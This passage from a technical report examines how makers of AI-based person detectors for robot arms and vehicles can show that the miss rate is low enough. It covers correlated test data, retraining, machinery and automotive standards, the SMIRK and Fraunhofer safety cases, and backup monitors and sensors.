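Images of the same sign are not independent, however, and even a small departure from independence can push the failure rate over the limit. Suppose the network misses 10 per cent of images of ordinary signs, but one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses half of its images. The per-image miss rate rises only from 10 to 10.04 per cent. But confirmation fails for 39 per cent of faded signs, which adds 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ to the failure rate, nearly twice the limit.

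Pai, who wrote the study, acknowledges that the images are correlated. He replies that the formula is only for setting requirements, and that engineers must verify them with data that have the real correlations. This is reasonable as long as the engineers also test the requirement for whole taxi operations, because a network can meet the per-image requirement and still fail too often, as with the faded signs.

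Testing whole operations need not take much more testing than checking the per-image miss rate. By the study's calculation, engineers need about 26,400 independent images to check that rate to within 1.2 percentage points at 99.9 per cent confidence, and these may have to come from almost as many separate approaches to a sign. Pai notes that this figure is pessimistic and that other methods could need fewer images. About 34,500 approaches without a failure would directly demonstrate the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at the same confidence, and about 15,000 would do so at 95 per cent. These two figures don't depend on how errors are spread over the 12 images. Direct testing is feasible here because the limit is loose, which it can be because the pilots are there as well.

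### Few sites and simulated people

Whole encounters can be correlated too. Suppose one factory in 50 has a corner that makes the detector miss one in 100 of all the people who approach the arm at that factory. Averaged over all factories, the miss rate is then at least 2 × 10⁻⁴. A maker who records thirty million encounters at 20 factories has a 67 per cent chance of including no such factory. The usual formula would then give a bound of 10⁻⁷, which is 2,000 times too low. Recording for longer at the same 20 factories would not make the maker more likely to include one. For a 95 per cent chance, the maker would need 149 factories.

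*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds a related effect over time. A system needs more testing afterwards when its failures occur one after another than when the same number are scattered.

A maker can measure how much results differ between sites. Waymo's figures are encouraging because its injury crash rates varied less than human drivers' did. The human rates ranged from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates in its five areas ranged only from 0.52 to 0.86. But none of those areas gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways.

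Simulation can supply enough encounters, but it loses the main advantage of random sampling. A program can render thirty million workers, but only with the clothes, postures and lamps that its developers built in, so the resulting bound applies only to the simulated population. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible for software in general. The remaining doubt is about the test equipment and the program that judges whether each result is correct. Staged tests with actors have a similar weakness, since people who know they are in a test may not move like people at work.

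### When the detector changes

Makers retrain their detectors, often because a test has revealed a miss. The new network has different weights, so strictly speaking the old results describe a different detector. Suppose the maker with 1,000 arms retrains every three months. Each version then has about five million encounters before the next one replaces it, which is enough for a bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷ at best. Running the arms for more years doesn't lower the bound for any version to 10⁻⁷.

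Programmers who fix ordinary software usually change a few lines and can examine what depends on them. Even so, Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and that only a long run without failures afterwards gives confidence that the fix did no harm. Retraining can change the network's response to every image, including images of people it used to detect. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, similarly argues that every software update, change of equipment or new area can make a driverless car's past data less predictive.

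Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that researchers commonly do this with safety systems, that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles count most because the fleet has grown. It tests each new release separately before putting it on the road. The pooled crash rate is therefore good evidence about how Waymo develops and releases software, but weaker evidence about the release now on the road. Littlewood and Strigini's formula suggests that even after 20 releases that all turned out well, someone who started with no opinion should give the next one a 1 in 22 chance of being worse than required.

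The maker of a person detector can test a new version of the network by replaying all the old encounters through it, because what a worker does before the arm reacts doesn't depend on the detector. This is harder with a complete self-driving car, because the car's decisions change what happens next, and a recording of an old drive may not show what a new version would face. If the old encounters were a fair sample, they are a fair sample for the new detector too, as long as the cameras and sites haven't changed and the maker has kept the recordings out of training. If the maker retrains on the misses and then replays the same encounters, the misses will be gone, but the result will show very little about how the detector performs on other workers. Choosing between many versions by their scores on the same recordings causes a milder form of this problem.

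Other researchers try to carry the old evidence over mathematically. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises several extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that do this. Some count failure-free operation before a change as evidence for the changed system, assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption is in doubt for a retrained network, so the maker would need separate evidence for it, such as a replay on unseen recordings.

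In another extension, "confidence bootstrapping", the maker starts with a small fleet, makes a claim only about the near future, and adds machines as hours without a failure accumulate. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, after 100,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 100,000 without one is one half, but the chance of another 5,000 is 95 per cent. A maker who wanted 95 per cent confidence in each next step could therefore add only about 5 per cent to the total running time before reviewing the evidence again. At that rate, going from 100,000 hours to three million takes about 70 steps. Retraining would interrupt the sequence unless the maker could show that the new version is at least as good as the old one.

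## How do standards and safety cases combine the two kinds of evidence?

A stop function can fail because a relay wears out or because a programmer made a mistake, and functional safety standards treat the two differently. The relay's failure is a random hardware failure. Relays of one type wear out at a fairly steady rate, so engineers can add up the rates for all the parts and compare the total with the hourly limit for the performance level. The programmer's mistake leads to a systematic failure. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, defines this as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can eliminate. For systematic failures, the standards generally require a development process instead of a calculated rate, and its specifications, reviews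 and tests become more demanding as the integrity level rises.

A learned detector's misses do not fit neatly into either category, systematic or random failures, and how they are classified affects what its maker has to show. If they are treated as systematic, a list of attributes and tests covering their combinations could count as part of a good process, but if they are treated as random, the maker has to show a miss rate.

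### Systematic in cause, random in timing

A miss fits the definition of a systematic failure well. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, so if it misses a worker in grey overalls in one picture, it will miss them in that picture every time until someone changes the network.

In *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, a bachelor's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology and the Swedish research institute RISE, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) argue that machinery standards assume deterministic systems, while a learned model may give different outputs for identical inputs. A maker can remove most of that variation by freezing the network. The greater difficulty is that no two pictures of a factory floor are identical, and nobody can predict which small differences will make the network miss someone.

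Process requirements also work less well for a network than for an ordinary program. Reviewers can compare a program with its specification, but nobody can write down exactly what a person looks like in pixels. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (2026), Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS say that the training data take the place of the specification. A reviewer can check whether those data include crouching people, but not whether the network has learned to find them. A careful process may leave a small program with no faults, but developers of a detector usually know that it still misses people.

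The main reason to require a rate is that the remaining misses occur with some frequency. Even if the network doesn't change, its misses occur at unpredictable times because people crouch in dim light at unpredictable times. A given chance of injury is equally bad for the worker whether a relay or a network causes the injury.

The usual methods for hardware still don't apply to detectors. A relay's failure rate is roughly the same in two factories that load it equally, but a detector's miss rate varies from site to site. Two relays of the same type fail largely independently, while two copies of one network miss the same people. It therefore seems best to treat a miss as systematic in its cause and random in its timing. The maker needs a good process to reduce misses and a measured rate to know how many remain.

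### What the documents require

No published machinery standard explains how to do both for a learned detector. TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. Kurzidem and colleagues find that the machinery standards mostly hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software and give little guidance on how to meet them.

The most relevant document is IEC 62998-1, which covers sensors that protect people from machines. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) is a draft of the full standard that will replace a 2019 technical specification. National committees could vote on the draft until 1 May 2026, and publication is planned for September 2027. The draft focuses on systematic capability, a scale from SC 1 to SC 4 for confidence that a component's design is good enough for a given SIL.

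In the draft, detection is part of systematic capability. Makers have to specify which objects the sensor must detect, their physical properties, and the environmental conditions in which it must work. An annex gives body sizes for children. That is close to an attribute list. But the draft also limits how often environmental interference may make a sensor lose its ability to detect, and an annex lists the demand rates behind these limits. This resembles the earlier step of dividing an hourly target by the number of encounters. (The draft also sets a minimum "coverage probability", but in measurement this term means the chance that a true value, such as a person's distance, lies within the stated margin. It has nothing to do with test coverage.)

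The draft therefore combines process requirements with limits on failures. Its definition of a loss of detection is a weak point because it counts only failures within the "limits of use" that the manufacturer specifies. If those limits mention dust and light but not clothing, missing someone in an unusual coat counts as a failure. It doesn't count if they list four kinds of clothing and the coat isn't one of them. A manufacturer could meet a strict limit on failures by writing narrow limits of use, so customers have to read the failure limit and the limits of use together.

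ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, uses each kind of evidence for a different purpose. It covers systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough, such as a camera system that overlooks people in fog. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the process, based on the draft standard. Developers first test the system in the hazardous scenarios they know about. They then look for unknown scenarios that lead to hazardous behaviour and estimate how likely the system is to encounter one. They add any they find to the known scenarios. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and start again.

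Coverage tests suit known scenarios, but the estimate for unknown ones needs representative encounters or a method such as Good–Turing. A manufacturer who tests only combinations of listed attributes has addressed the known scenarios but still lacks that estimate.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, adds a development cycle for learned components. As Kurzidem and colleagues describe it, developers define safety requirements, collect data based on the operating domain, choose a model, measure its performance, compare its errors with the requirements and deal with the weaknesses they find. They repeat this until they have enough evidence for a safety argument. If they cannot meet a requirement, they have to renegotiate it with the people who set it.

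ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series that would apply beyond road vehicles, is still in preparation. Part 1 will contain requirements for AI inside a safety function and for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. Engineers are to use Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards, so any hourly targets will presumably come from those. Part 3 will give examples. Comments on a committee draft of that part closed on 11 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC catalogue entry, also titled *Artificial intelligence*. Kurzidem and colleagues called the series the most promising of the coming standards but said nobody could use it yet.

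### The safety case for SMIRK

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a defined use. Borg and colleagues published one for SMIRK, a system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. They followed ISO 21448 and AMLAS, a method from the University of York that produces 34 documents in six stages. They kept the operating domain simple by limiting it to a rural road by day in clear weather, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

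In SMIRK, a radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds, and a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a person. A second network, the monitor, rejects the image if it differs too much from the training data. The monitor is meant to keep the car from braking for boxes and cones that the first network mistakes for people.

For the coverage evidence, the team listed six attributes: the person's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and crossing angle, and the speed of the car. These have 2,430 combinations, which a generator reduced to 25 scenarios. The generator also produced 13 scenarios in which a cube, cone or similar shape crossed the road. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with people, but it still hit the person in two of them, where the person started 20 metres or less from the car. It never braked for a shape,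 and it also passed when the team varied the settings at random by up to 10 per cent.

Borg and colleagues report complete pairwise coverage, but their suite of 25 scenarios is too small for that. Six appearances and five angles form 30 pairs, and each scenario can include only one. The suite covers 21 of the 30. For example, the construction worker never walks straight towards the car or straight away from it, although a woman in business clothes does walk towards it.

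The rate evidence came from 208,884 rendered images, which engineers who had not developed the model used to test it. The main results were:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, up to 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed person, up to 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, up to 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
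| Runs of five images with two or more misses, up to 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement. But for the last row, they compare the result with a limit of 3 per cent, while the requirement is that 99 per cent of five-image runs have no more than one miss. SMIRK with its monitor does not meet that requirement as worded.

The monitor solved the problem of false detections but made misses within 50 metres about 18 times as common. It added 2,762 misses, 92 per cent of them of the construction worker. The first network and the monitor had both trained on only three human figures, none in work clothes, so the monitor apparently rejected the worker because he looked too different from them. The test images showed three other figures, including the worker, each in about a third of the images. SMIRK therefore missed the worker in roughly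 8 per cent of the images of him within 50 metres, above the limit of 7 per cent. The team checked the limits separately only for the child, whom they considered the most difficult case.

SMIRK continues to ignore an object once the monitor has rejected it, so one wrong rejection can affect a whole encounter. The worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked in all four. If it failed to brake for the worker in 8 per cent of encounters, it would still pass four such tests about 70 per cent of the time. The coverage test was therefore too small to reveal the weakness. The overall miss rate did not reveal it either, because it combines the worker with the other figures. To see the weakness, one has to calculate the miss rate separately for each value on the list.

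Even if SMIRK had met every limit, that would not show it is safe enough, because the team adapted the limits from earlier research instead of deriving them from a tolerable rate of harm. The team notes that the driver can still brake if SMIRK misses someone. The list of pedestrians is complete only because it comes from the simulator's catalogue, which has eight human figures. The team says nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle and presents the safety case as an example for others to examine. They published the results in enough detail for outsiders to find problems like these.

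### Revising the list and the requirement

Kurzidem and colleagues worked on a real detector for a robot arm in a production hall that people share with driverless transport vehicles. The arm must stop for people but not for the vehicles. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth from different angles.

The team started from a requirement that a forceful collision between the arm and a person be improbable. They consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the network from this goal at the outset, so they use the cycle from ISO/PAS 8800 to refine the requirements as they learn more. Each entry in the list for the operating domain gives limits and the assumptions behind them, such as that people walk at no more than 1.6 metres per second. The team refines this list in the same way, adding anything else the detector turns out to be sensitive to.

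So far the team has found three groups of weaknesses. The detector misses people behind the boxes they are carrying, people in unusual postures (such as bending to tie a shoe), and people whose clothing hides their normal appearance (such as a fire protection suit). Because the team expects to keep adding entries, the argument doesn't depend on the first list being complete. In the test, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people marked in the images, or 25 per cent. This is not an estimate of how often it would miss people in the hall, because the team looked for situations in which detectors struggle and deliberately included hidden and fully covered people in the test set.

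The team nevertheless compares this figure with PL b, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They calculate how many successive frames the detector would need if a single detection were enough to stop the arm:

0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵, which gives n ≥ 9.

They point out that this is valid only if errors in successive frames are independent, with no systematic weaknesses. Their own findings contradict that condition, since someone tying a shoe stays bent over for far longer than nine frames. If one encounter in 1,000 involved a person the detector never sees, and there were ten encounters an hour, the detector would miss someone 0.01 times an hour, however many frames the team combined. That rate is 1,000 times the PL b limit.

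The inequality also compares a probability for one set of nine frames with a limit for an hour. At ten encounters an hour with nine frames each, independent errors would give 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, four times the limit. Two more frames per encounter would bring the rate below the limit, so the mismatch in units is a much smaller problem than the lack of independence.

Kurzidem and colleagues plan another round of development and do not claim that their detector is ready. They also think testing alone can never supply enough data, so they want to add evidence about properties such as robustness. One example test allows slight noise in clear images to cause no more than 0.01 per cent new errors. A detector could pass that test and still miss everyone in a fire protection suit, because the test compares each image only with a noisier version of itself.

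Renegotiating a requirement could be useful or dangerous. If the team finds that the detector cannot reach PL b and the factory responds by slowing the arm, a miss does less harm, so a higher miss rate may be acceptable. If the factory agrees to a weaker limit without changing the machine, the workers are no safer. A safety case should therefore record what changed in the machine each time the target changed.

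In their thesis, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson documented their system carefully but had little data. They followed the machinery standards ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1 and borrowed methods from ISO/PAS 8800. Despite the thesis's title, the system recognises individuals and decides whether to let them into a hazardous area, so its dangerous error is to admit someone without permission. The best version reached 97 per cent accuracy with a limited set of people in a fixed setting. If one unauthorised person an hour tried to enter and the system wrongly admitted 3 per cent of them, it would fail dangerously 0.03 times an hour, which is 3,000 times the PL b limit. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson conclude that such systems need more data, wider testing and better-adapted standards.

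### How far a backup relaxes the target

All these developers expect some misses to remain and rely on something else to deal with them. The formula from the beginning of this report shows whether such a measure relaxes the target for the detector. Let c be the share of the detector's misses in which the backup still stops the machine in time. Then

allowed miss rate = T / (k × h × (1 − c)),

where T is the hourly target, k the number of encounters per hour and h the probability that a miss leads to harm if the backup fails too. For the packing arm, a backup that catches nine misses in ten raises the allowed miss rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. As with any second channel, the maker has to measure c on the people the detector misses.

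Run-time monitors are meant to flag images in which the detector has probably missed someone. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compare the internal signals of a detector, YOLOv8, with those of DINO, a general image model. They trained a third network to make the two sets of signals agree for images in which the detector finds everyone and differ for images in which it misses someone. During use, poor agreement suggests that the detector has missed someone.

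They tested the monitor on 2,693 everyday photographs showing 10,777 people. They set it to reject about 5 per cent of the images in which the detector had found everyone. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people, up from 64.3 per cent without the monitor. In images with rain, snow or fog, the share rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. The miss rate therefore fell by a factor of 2.3 in the everyday photographs and 1.2 in bad weather.

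If these factors applied to encounters near the packing arm, the monitor would raise the allowed miss rate only slightly, from 10⁻⁷ to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, or to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in poor conditions. The false alarms would also be a problem. At 25 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means more than one false alarm per second on average, so an arm that stopped for each one would hardly move. A maker could require several suspect frames in a row before stopping the arm, but would then have to measure the monitor's performance again for whole encounters.

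The benefit also depends on what the machine does when the monitor raises an alarm. A robot arm can stop, which protects a person the detector has missed. SMIRK's monitor instead cancels braking when an image looks unfamiliar. This was a reasonable way to prevent false braking, but it left people who looked unfamiliar without protection.

Conventional sensors can relax the target much further. If a light curtain stops the arm in time for any object that enters the danger zone, it protects people regardless of what the detector reports, so the detector needs no integrity target for that zone. However, the arm then also stops for trolleys, which the learned detector was meant to prevent.

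A maker can reduce this cost by using two zones. The detector slows the arm when a person is still several metres away, and the conventional sensor stops it when anything comes very close. If the sensor can stop the arm in time even from full speed, a miss by the detector leads only to a more abrupt stop. If the sensor can stop it only from reduced speed, the detector is still part of the safety function and needs a target. In the terms of IEC's draft, sensors detect people in a "safety-related zone" and support normal production in an "automation-related zone". The choice of conventional sensors is also growing. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, June 2026) describes a device for robots that uses sound, so the colour of someone's overalls should make little difference to it.

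The backup in the Fraunhofer project is harder to assess. Conventional software looks for movement in the camera images, so it can detect a person the network misses. But both may miss someone who is standing still or whom a pallet hides from all three cameras. The transport vehicles also move, so if the arm stops for every movement, it will stop for them. If the software instead ignores movement that the network has labelled as a vehicle, it depends on the network again. Kurzidem and colleagues give no detection rate for this backup, so it does not yet justify a higher miss rate for the network, though it adds some reassurance.

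Feedback from the field comes too late to help the person the detector missed, so it does not change c. It can help correct the list and the estimated rate, but only if someone notices the misses. Most misses probably injure nobody and leave no trace unless another sensor, such as a conventional backup, records that a person was there.

If the maker retrains the network on the recorded misses, the new version needs its own evidence. ISO/IEC TR 5469 likewise warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification, and that repeated training on observed cases can favour common situations over rare but critical ones.
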